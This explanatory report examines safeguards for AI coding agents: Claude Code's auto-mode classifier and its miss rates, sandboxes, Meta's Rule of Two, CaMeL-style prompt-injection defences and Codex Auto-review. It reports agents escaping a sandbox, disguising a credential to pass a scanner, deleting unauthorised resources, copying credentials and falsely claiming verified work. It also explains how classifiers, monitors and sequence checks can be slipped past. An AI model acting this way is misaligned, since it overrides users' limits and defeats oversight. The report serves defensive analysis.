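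Interrupting a running agent works when it drifts off course over several minutes, but not when a single command does the damage, as with the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. Such commands need to be checked before they run. They seem to be rare, since only 0.8% of the sampled calls appeared irreversible, so a person could review them with some care if they could be reliably identified.

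Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because such a rule would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. Users could comply by clicking "approve" without reading the command. Anthropic sells the agent and so benefits if governments agree, but the later study of testers supports its argument.

### Which actions auto mode checks

In auto mode, Claude Code usually begins work on a request without permission prompts. The table shows how it handles different actions, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current guide, and the March announcement.

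| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | Runs at once, though Claude Code may ask the first time the agent reads outside the project folder |
| Editing most files in the project folder | Runs at once, because the user can review the edits later through version control |
| A specific command that the user has approved in advance, such as running the tests | Runs at once |
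| Most other shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and the start of another agent | Goes to the classifier |
| A command that the user's settings mark as "ask" | Goes to the user |
| A command that the user's settings forbid | Never runs |

Auto mode ignores overly broad approval rules in the user's settings. By June 2026, nearly half of terminal users of Claude Code had written a rule to approve some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered every program written in a language such as Python, which amounts to approving almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. Auto mode restores a check that those users had removed.

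The classifier is a language model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the files and web pages because they may contain prompt injections. A separate check scans the files and pages as they come in and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

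The classifier did worse at catching overeager actions when Anthropic gave it everything. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that the user had plainly requested. Under the compromise between the two, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

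Each decision takes up to two steps. First, a quick filter passes or flags the action, with instructions to flag it when in doubt. If the action is flagged, the model reviews the same material and reasons at length before deciding. Most actions pass the quick filter, so the slower step adds little delay.

### How the classifier decides what the user authorised

In another case from Anthropic's internal log of overeager actions, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code, and it may exist on the user's machine, on a shared server or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was permanent and the user may have meant only the branches on their machine.

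In other cases from the log, one agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. A third prepared to post a script to an outside code-sharing service to get help debugging it, although the user might have considered the script confidential. The log contains only incidents that someone at Anthropic noticed, so it gives examples of overeager actions but doesn't measure how common they are.

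Under Anthropic's current guide, a user who wants the agent to overwrite a branch's history on the server has to name both the action and the branch. General permission for that type of action does not lift the block, and an approval normally covers one action. Users cannot lift some blocks from within the conversation. To send data to certain outside destinations, for example, they have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

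Restrictions need much less precision. If the user writes "don't push" (don't upload changes to the server), the classifier blocks every push until the user lifts the restriction. The agent cannot lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. When Lemkin told Replit's agent to freeze the code, no second model enforced the instruction in this way.

A restriction typed into the conversation can still be lost. The classifier rereads the conversation before each decision, so it won't see the restriction if the harness's summary of a long conversation leaves it out. Anthropic recommends a rule in the settings for anything that must never happen.

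### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not try to get around the block. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. A mistaken block therefore usually adds one attempt and does not end the run.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. This limits an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. It also helps when the classifier lacks information about a company's systems and keeps blocking legitimate work.

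Some runs, such as a job that starts automatically at night, have no user to ask. In March 2026, Claude Code ended these runs when they reached either limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. A few mistaken blocks no longer end an overnight job, but an overeager agent can also keep trying after it is blocked, and each attempt is another chance for the classifier to wrongly approve an action.

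Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the request depends on them. This is in tension with the February study, which described such pauses as an important kind of oversight. In that study, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The user could have answered a question about which branches to clean up in a few seconds, and asking would have been better than either a deletion or a block.

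### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic published three test results with its March announcement. The table shows the quick filter's errors and those of the complete classifier.

| Test set | What the rate measures | Quick filter only | Complete classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked (false positives) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed (false negatives) | 6.6% | 17% |
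| 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | Dangerous actions allowed (false negatives) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower step removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from actions that agents really attempted.

The 17% figure is also the least certain of the three. If each of the 52 actions counts once, 17% means nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The quick filter's 6.6% is not a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Averaging would reduce the effect of the model's randomness, but it would not make the 52 actions more representative of all the others.

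The true rate for new actions may well be higher than 17%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the quick filter and to choose what information the classifier receives, and a system usually does somewhat better on the cases used to adjust it.

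In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The problem is probably hard to fix because people expect an assistant to work out some steps from a short request but disagree about which ones.

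Nobody knows what share of actions is dangerous, but suppose it is one in 1,000. Of 10,000 actions, ten would then be dangerous. The classifier would block about eight of those and allow about two (17%). It would also block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions (0.4%). With a false-negative rate of 9%, it would allow about one dangerous action, and with a rate of 30%, about three.

Of the 48 blocks in this example, 40 would be mistakes. Users can override most blocks, and someone who has learned that five out of six are wrong may override the correct ones too without much thought. Approval fatigue could therefore return, though users would face 48 decisions instead of thousands.

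The number of blocks is also a poor measure of how much good the classifier does. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and checks about 26 actions per session, about 10% of sessions would include a block even if none of the actions were dangerous.

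### Later tests of auto mode

Anthropic has published more evidence since March. It hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After seeing some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether the code is public. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic had not seen these attacks, this is better evidence than the 52 actions it had used for tuning. However, deliberate attacks may differ from the overeager steps of an agent that is trying to help.

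Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

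This evidence is weaker than it appears because users chose their own mode. People who work on live systems may prefer manual approval, and their sessions would contain more serious harm in any mode. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions more often for trivial reasons, the share of serious cases among them would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

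### Auto mode, no checks and careful review

Without any checks, all ten dangerous actions in the earlier example would run. A user who caught 13.6% of them, as the paid testers did, would stop one or two. The real number may be lower, because the testers saw clearly dangerous commands, and overeager actions tend to look reasonable. Auto mode would stop about eight. A careful reviewer who caught 95% would usually stop nine or all ten, but might have to read 10,000 requests, which would take about 28 hours at ten seconds each.

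Auto mode is therefore a large improvement for someone who would otherwise switch off the prompts or click through them, but probably worse for someone who reads each one. Anthropic agreed in March, writing that auto mode was not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and repeated that advice in August while making auto mode the default. The main change was that the August announcement compared auto mode with a typical user instead of a careful one.

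The study of testers gives some support for that choice. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, the testers refused only six. Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89% to less than 90%.

Anthropic kept the existing setting for users who had chosen a mode themselves and moved those who had not to automatic approval. The second group presumably includes people who left the prompts on because they found them useful. Everyone who was moved gets a notice and can switch back with a keystroke, but anyone who overlooks the notice now has a weaker check than before.

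Two Anthropic employees told Willison that "almost every single person" at the company uses auto mode. In one session at the company, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier blocked the commands. In another session, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. These cases show that the classifier is useful and how much damage a single miss could do.

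A careful user can combine the two approaches by staying in auto mode and adding "ask" rules for the few commands that could do serious damage, such as those that change a live service. Someone who sees two prompts a day will probably read them more closely than someone who sees 200. The testers' poor results at the start of their sessions give reason to doubt this, but the testers had not chosen which commands to review, while a developer who writes an "ask" rule already knows why the command matters.

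### Approval modes in Codex

Google's Gemini CLI launched with much the same default as Claude Code. By mid-2026, according to OpenAI's documentation, OpenAI's Codex instead had separate settings for what the agent is technically able to do and when it has to ask. Codex normally works inside a sandbox and asks only when it needs to go beyond it, for example to edit files in another folder. Claude Code also has a sandbox, though it is optional. Anthropic reports that it reduced permission prompts by 84%.

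In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a second agent answers these requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The second agent can approve or refuse an action that already needed approval, but it cannot widen the sandbox for later actions. If it refuses, Codex must find a substantially safer method or stop and ask the user.

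The table compares Auto-review, as OpenAI described it in mid-2026, with Claude Code's current auto mode.

| | Codex with Auto-review | Claude Code in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews by default | The user, who can switch to Auto-review | The classifier |
| What runs without review | Anything the sandbox already allows | File reads, most edits in the project folder and commands the user has specifically approved |
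| What the model reviews | Actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary, including visits to new websites | Nearly everything else, whether or not a sandbox is on |
| What it is meant to block | Sending out secrets, searching for credentials, weakening security, serious irreversible damage | Much the same, plus many specific commands |
| The setting with the fewest checks | Full access, with no sandbox and no prompts | Bypass permissions, which skips nearly all prompts |

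Codex runs most of the agent's work inside a sandbox, so a reviewer's mistake matters only when an action would go outside it. But nobody reviews the commands that the sandbox allows, which could include deleting a morning's unsaved work in the project folder. Claude Code's classifier does review such commands. Before running one that might discard recent changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and tells the classifier. But when no sandbox is on, a mistake by the classifier can affect anything the user's account can reach.

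In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) present Auto-review as a safer default for coding agents. According to OpenAI figures in a summary of their post on another forum, sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it receives. That approval rate has the same weakness as Claude Code's 93%.

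Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to test the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available in July 2026 against 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. When Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review on, a reduction of about two-thirds. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode.

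The result for Claude is weak evidence of how well auto mode works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks bypassed. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in total, so there were almost no otherwise successful attacks for the classifier to catch. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% for new scenarios of the same kind. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who practised on the current ones might do better. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, which could change the comparison.

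OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the settings the company uses for its own work, which turn Auto-review on, require Codex to stay in the sandbox and restrict which websites it can reach. Anthropic likewise recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, not in place of one. In Anthropic's March test, the classifier let through roughly one in six overeager actions, and a sandbox could limit the damage such actions do.

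## Sandboxes and virtual machines that limit what an agent can reach

A sandbox limits the damage from dangerous actions that permission prompts and classifiers miss. If an agent cannot open a file, it cannot leak the file's contents, whether it misunderstood the task or followed a planted instruction.

Anthropic divides the risk from an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and checks have lowered the chance, but the possible damage has grown because developers give agents more access. In May 2026 the company wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access was now routine. If an agent fails a tenth as often but each failure does a hundred times as much damage, the expected loss is ten times higher.

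Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and it notes that more capable models are better at finding routes nobody thought to block. An escape usually has a specific cause that an engineer can fix, unlike a classifier's misses, which often have no single cause.

### Why an agent needs both file and network limits

An SSH key is a small file that lets its holder log in to a server without a password, and many programmers keep one on their computers. A coding agent that follows a planted instruction to steal this key has to read the file and then send it to the attacker.

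Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to limit both files and the network. Without network limits, the agent can send out any file it can read. With only network limits, it can't send files out directly, but it could alter a program that the computer later runs outside the sandbox, where no network limits apply.

Claude Code's file limits apply mainly to writing, according to Anthropic's guide *Sandboxing* as of May 2026. Commands can change files only in the project folder, but they can read almost the whole computer, probably including the user's SSH key, unless the user adds a rule against it. By default, the network limit is therefore the main protection against the key being sent elsewhere. All traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of approved domains and asks the user about new ones. The proxy doesn't inspect encrypted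 traffic, and Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can give data a way out. It is therefore safer to block access to a valuable key file as well.

The same limits might not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which involved no attacker. Claude Code's default sandbox would probably have let the agent read the Railway token it found in an unrelated file. The proxy would then have stopped the request to Railway and asked the user for approval, unless somebody had already approved that domain. Somebody may well have, since PocketOS kept its data with Railway. In that case, only a token with narrower permissions or a delay before Railway carried out the deletion would have helped.

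Keeping the credential out of the agent's environment is safer. Claude Code on the web, which Anthropic released in October 2025, runs in a sandbox on the company's servers. When the agent wants to upload code to GitHub, it presents a limited credential to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy attaches the user's real GitHub credential only after checking that the upload goes to the permitted branch. An attacker who took over the agent could still upload bad code to that branch, but could not steal the real credential and use it elsewhere.

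### Anthropic's three arrangements

By May 2026, Anthropic was isolating its agents in three ways, depending on where the agent ran and how well its users could judge a command.

| | Temporary container | Operating-system sandbox | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Anthropic uses it | Code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service | Claude Code on a developer's machine | Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work |
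| What it protects | The user's computer, Anthropic's servers and other customers | Files outside the project from changes, and data from unapproved destinations | Everything on the computer outside the folders the user shares |
| What it costs | A short start-up delay, no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own file system | Little speed, but some tools don't work in it and the user has to judge exceptions | The time to start a whole virtual machine, and less visibility for security software |
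| Who configures it | Anthropic | The developer or the employer's administrators | The user chooses the folders, and administrators can restrict the choice |

The container is the easiest option for users because they have nothing to set up. It runs on Anthropic's servers and lasts for only one session. Anthropic's main task here is a conventional one: keeping customers' code away from its own systems and from other customers. Anthropic acknowledges that this isolation also limits how much Claude can do.

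Claude Code's operating-system sandbox, introduced in October 2025, uses features of macOS and Linux to limit sandboxed commands and any programs they start. In Anthropic's internal use, it reduced permission prompts by 84%, which is plausible because commands inside the sandbox no longer need approval. But that figure measures interruptions, and Anthropic published no comparison of the harm done with and without the sandbox.

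A developer has to turn this sandbox on and, on Linux, install two supporting programs first. In May 2026 it did not run directly on Windows. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning, which the developer may overlook, and runs commands without the sandbox. Anthropic provides a setting that stops the commands instead.

The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the permission rules instead, and an agent that controls the screen acts on the user's real desktop. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it outside. This keeps the agent useful but again relies on a user who may be tired of approving requests. Administrators can turn this option off.

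Anthropic expects less technical knowledge from Cowork's users, so it chose a boundary that doesn't require them to read commands. The virtual machine has its own operating system and can access only the folders the user has shared and Claude's settings folder. Passwords and keys stay in the computer's credential store. A command can still ruin a shared folder, but Cowork can share a folder as read-only or allow changes but not deletions.

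A link inside a shared folder can point to files outside it, so Anthropic advises developers to check where a link leads before deciding whether to allow access. The Reddit user's agent deleted live files through such links.

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant exceptions. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working entirely. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside the machine and kept code execution inside, a change it says had little effect on security. It also moved out local connectors, which link Claude to other software on the computer. Anthropic now treats a connector like any other program a user installs, so the virtual machine doesn't limit the damage a malicious one could do.

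### What Anthropic's boundaries missed

Claude Code used to process a project's settings before the user had said whether they trusted the folder, so a malicious project could run its own code immediately. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer.

Cowork's list of approved domains included Anthropic's own service, which accepts file uploads, and an outsider reported that data could leave through those uploads. Anthropic's proxy now allows only requests that carry the session's own credential.

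Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can now retrieve event logs afterwards, though Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

In the upload case, the virtual machine worked as designed, and the failure was in a proxy that Anthropic had written. Anthropic concludes that developers should be wary of components they build themselves, because widely used isolation software has withstood many more attacks. It also now regards approving a domain as permission to use everything the domain offers, so even a short list of approved domains can let data out if one of them accepts uploads from anyone.

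In an internal exercise in February 2026, an employee was tricked by a colleague into asking Claude Code to steal data, and it completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that checks whether the user wanted an action doesn't protect against this, because the user has been tricked into wanting it. Limits on which files and network destinations an agent can reach apply regardless of who made the request.

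### Isolation in OpenAI's Codex

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in May 2026, the cloud version of Codex begins each task with a setup phase that can use the internet and any secrets the user has provided, for example to install software. The system then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off the internet before the agent starts. An agent misled by a file in the project would find none of those secrets to steal and, with the internet off, would have no obvious way to send anything out. However, it also couldn't download a missing component halfway through the task.

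On a developer's machine, Codex uses the same macOS and Linux features as Claude Code, but its sandbox is on by default. Commands can write only in the project folder and have no network access. This difference probably matters more than any technical detail, because many people never change defaults. Codex also makes the folder containing the project's version history read-only, so a bad command could delete changes not yet recorded there, but not earlier recorded versions.

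Once a user turns on network access, Codex can reach any destination unless the user also turns on a separate filter, whereas Claude Code's sandbox still checks each domain. For web searches, Codex by default uses OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of live ones. This reduces exposure to newly planted instructions, although OpenAI still tells users not to trust the results.

OpenAI (2026) sets limits on Codex that its own employees can't override. It also partly addresses the visibility problem that Anthropic's customers raised. When security software reports that Codex did something unusual, an AI system reads Codex's record of the request, tool calls and approvals, and passes its analysis to the security team. The record helps explain why a file changed, for example, when the security software can report only that it did.

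### Meta's Rule of Two

File and network limits control each kind of access separately, but many attacks need a combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties an agent can have:

- **A:** it processes text from people the user has no reason to trust.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

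Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these three in one session until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should not act without approval from a person or another reliable check.

An agent that manages an inbox reads email from strangers, has access to years of private correspondence, and sends replies. A stranger's email could therefore lead it to collect private messages and forward them. Meta describes three ways to prevent this.

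One way to limit an email agent is to let it read only messages from trusted senders. It then can't help with a message from a new customer, and an attacker who takes over a trusted friend's account can still reach it. Another is to run the agent somewhere with no private data, such as a test account, which is safe but useless to someone who wants help with their real email. A third is to let the agent write only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

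The third option keeps most of the agent's usefulness and is probably the best for an ordinary user. Its safety still depends on the user reading the drafts, and Meta acknowledges that people may approve them blindly. A planted instruction could also distort the agent's summary of the inbox, which the rule isn't designed to prevent.

ChatGPT Atlas had all three properties when its agent worked in the user's signed-in accounts. Logged-out mode removed most of B, the access to sensitive systems and private data. Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could research a topic on the open web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens private files. Any planted instruction it picked up would still be in its prompt, but the agent would have no way to send the files out.

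The rule covers attacks, and Meta says it isn't sufficient against an agent's own mistakes. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database using only B and C, since no outsider's text seems to have been involved. A developer who satisfies the rule still needs backups and separate databases.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, tracks individual pieces of data within a task. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

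1. A first model, which sees the request but not the email, writes a short program: get the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the address. This model can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, records that the address came from an email.
4. Before the interpreter sends the reminder, it checks the recipient against a policy. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, the interpreter can ask the user.

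An instruction planted in the email can't add a step, because the first model has finished writing the program before anything opens the email. The instruction could still make the second model return the attacker's address. Willison's two-model design from 2023 had this weakness, and CaMeL's last two steps address it.

Willison welcomes CaMeL because it doesn't rely on another model to recognise attacks. But he worries about asking ordinary people to write and maintain security policies, and the requests for approval could cause the same fatigue as other permission prompts.

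CaMeL's main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) measured this on AgentDojo, a standard test with simulated email, chat, banking and travel services, using 15 openly available models, 13 of them small enough for uses such as running an agent on a personal device. They also tested three other defences (Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT) in which the agent's model writes rules or a plan for software to enforce. Finally, they tested their own system, CapLite, which derives its rules from descriptions of the tools.

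| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks out of 13,935 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack but failed to complete more than half of the ordinary tasks. Many of these failures happened because the model didn't write a working program, which occurred in 68% of runs with the worst model. A stronger model would probably complete more tasks.

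*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result from an adapted version of CaMeL, which allowed none of 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59. Both papers promote a rival to CaMeL, so the researchers had more reason to tune their own systems than to tune CaMeL. In tests with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task took 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text with CaMeL as with no defence.

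CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent passed data from a database to another agent that sent messages. The second agent treated everything it received as its user's instructions, so text that the first had handled as untrusted became trusted. The paper's remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels. In the paper's tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The remedy also reduced the number of tasks completed, but only modestly for the strongest models.

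A browser or a desktop is harder still, because an agent normally has to look at the screen to decide what to do next. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the first model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for events such as a cookie notice appearing. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo. On the desktop test OSWorld, the best models kept at most 57% of their normal performance. CaMeL also doesn't prevent an attacker from using a misleading button on the page to send the agent down the wrong branch of its own plan, for example to a malicious website.

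### Whether tight boundaries make agents less useful

A boundary tight enough to be safe can also cut off access an agent needs to do its job. The losses under CaMeL show this, and so does the chat container, which can't damage the user's files because it can't reach them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards unsupervised tools. A strict rule could therefore leave a company less safe than a moderate rule would.

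For coding agents, however, a boundary often makes the agent more useful, because it can work inside the boundary without stopping to ask for permission. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by the OpenAI engineer Wiesen, describes how Codex had no sandbox on Windows in September 2025, so users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. A sandbox would have let routine work run without constant approval or full access. Most programming needs only one project folder and a few known websites, so the limits seldom block something the developer wants.

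Developers can also often give an agent narrower access that is still enough for its task. An agent that only analyses a database can work with read-only access, and one that fixes a bug can propose the change without being able to deploy it to the live service. In OpenAI's example, a file in the project contains instructions for such an agent to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. The agent may waste time or propose a bad change, but the project's rules stop the change from reaching customers.

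Some tasks can't be narrowed this way because the useful action and the harmful one need the same access. OpenAI describes an agent that pays invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent has access to the payment system, and the supplier and amount are within its limits. But renewing would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. A network limit can't distinguish this payment from an ordinary invoice, so the company needs a separate approval for new commitments.

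The objection is therefore weak for most coding work and much stronger for agents that handle email, money or a signed-in browser. A boundary such as a spending cap or a separate account can prevent the worst outcomes with these agents, but the user still relies on the model and on approvals to prevent harm within that boundary.

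## OpenAI's long-running agents and actions nobody authorised

An agent in a sandbox can still do harm with the access it has, so its safety depends partly on how well the model keeps to what the user asked. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in mid-2026, took more unauthorised actions than the model before it, even though more capable models understand instructions better. OpenAI attributes the increase partly to persistence, because a model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle has more chances to do something nobody wanted.

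### GPT-5.6's unauthorised actions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, with GPT-5.5 on coding work by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI cut off records of real sessions partway through and had both models continue from the same point. Another model simulated the results of tool calls, so neither could damage anything real. A monitoring model then read the reasoning behind each continuation and graded the last turn for severity from 0 to 4.

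Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's actual use of Sol. The card plots the rates in a chart but describes them in the text only as low. Even if only one session in 10,000 included such an action, a company that ran 100,000 sessions a week would have about ten such sessions a week.

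The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI had Sol pick the real continuation from a pair, Sol picked the simulated one 42% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. The result may not carry over to customers, because OpenAI's staff often run the model at its highest reasoning effort.

In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone. In another case, a remote job could not read its files, so Sol searched hidden stores of credentials and copied what it found to the remote machine to restart the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised it to search for or copy credentials. Sol also wrote in a research draft that it had computed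 and verified an equation, although it knew it had not.

OpenAI attributes these actions to the model's eagerness to finish and to its overly permissive reading of instructions, treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning effort explains part of the increase, and it saw stronger effects when the standing instructions emphasised persistence. This is plausible, but the card reports no experiment that varied persistence alone. OpenAI advises users to supervise Sol's coding work, particularly in long runs.

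Sol improved in other respects. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, it misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. It also resisted 91% of known prompt injections delivered through search and function calls, compared with about 70% for GPT-5.4. But it was worse than GPT-5.5 at staying within its user's instructions. Training against prompt injection teaches a model to recognise instructions from the wrong source, which doesn't help when the model has run out of permitted ways to carry out its user's genuine instructions.

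The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in a handful of cases when it had full access and no sandbox to limit the damage. It erased the user's entire home folder while trying to change where temporary files went. OpenAI called this an honest mistake, added safeguards and directed users towards safer permission modes.

### The long-running research model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes similar behaviour in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to the model and monitored their use.

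One task came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but contest entrants are instructed to submit their work on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending about an hour finding a way around the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, and then posted the result publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cite it.

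Text that the model found during the task overrode its instructions, which resembled a prompt injection, although the contest's organisers had not attacked anyone. The sandbox had seemed stronger than it was, partly because earlier models gave up when they reached the same obstacle. METR's time horizon would not reveal such a change in behaviour, because it doesn't measure what a model does when a rule blocks its task.

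In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner detected a credential in one attempt and blocked it. The model disguised the credential and tried again, telling the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access to the model.

### Why checks on single actions can miss a harmful sequence

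A check on single actions can approve every step of a sequence that it would reject as a whole. Suppose an agent preparing a sales report reads the customer list, which the report requires, then compresses a folder and uploads a file to an approved website. Each action is routine, but if the file contains the customer list, the agent has sent private data outside the company. A check that examines only the upload cannot detect this.

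Persistence makes the problem worse, because each refusal gives the agent information about what the check detects. Repeated attempts would help even an agent that learned nothing from refusals. If a check misses 17% of overeager actions, as auto mode's classifier did in Anthropic's March test, an agent that makes ten independent attempts has about an 84% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.83^10). Auto mode's limit on consecutive refusals helps for this reason.

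In response, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also built new tests from the failures it had seen. It found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, so it trained them to remember instructions better.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that everything they missed was of low severity, but it gives no numbers. One missed command would have stopped every process the agent had permission to stop on a shared computing system, but it timed out and did no damage. OpenAI seems to have rated the severity by the outcome rather than by what the agent attempted,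 and a similar command might not time out.

In tests for the GPT-5.6 card, monitors that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions. Anthropic's auto mode instead uses a classifier that never sees the agent's explanations. Reading the reasoning is valuable as long as the model does not disguise it. GPT-5.6 Sol could follow instructions about how to write its reasoning in about 1.3% of cases when the reasoning was roughly 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Both rates are low, but the increase is a concern because a model that can control how it writes its reasoning is better able to disguise it.

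OpenAI restored limited access to the long-running model several weeks before it published the account, and said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since then. On the day of publication, its investigators established that other OpenAI agents, running without such a monitor, had broken into another company's systems.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

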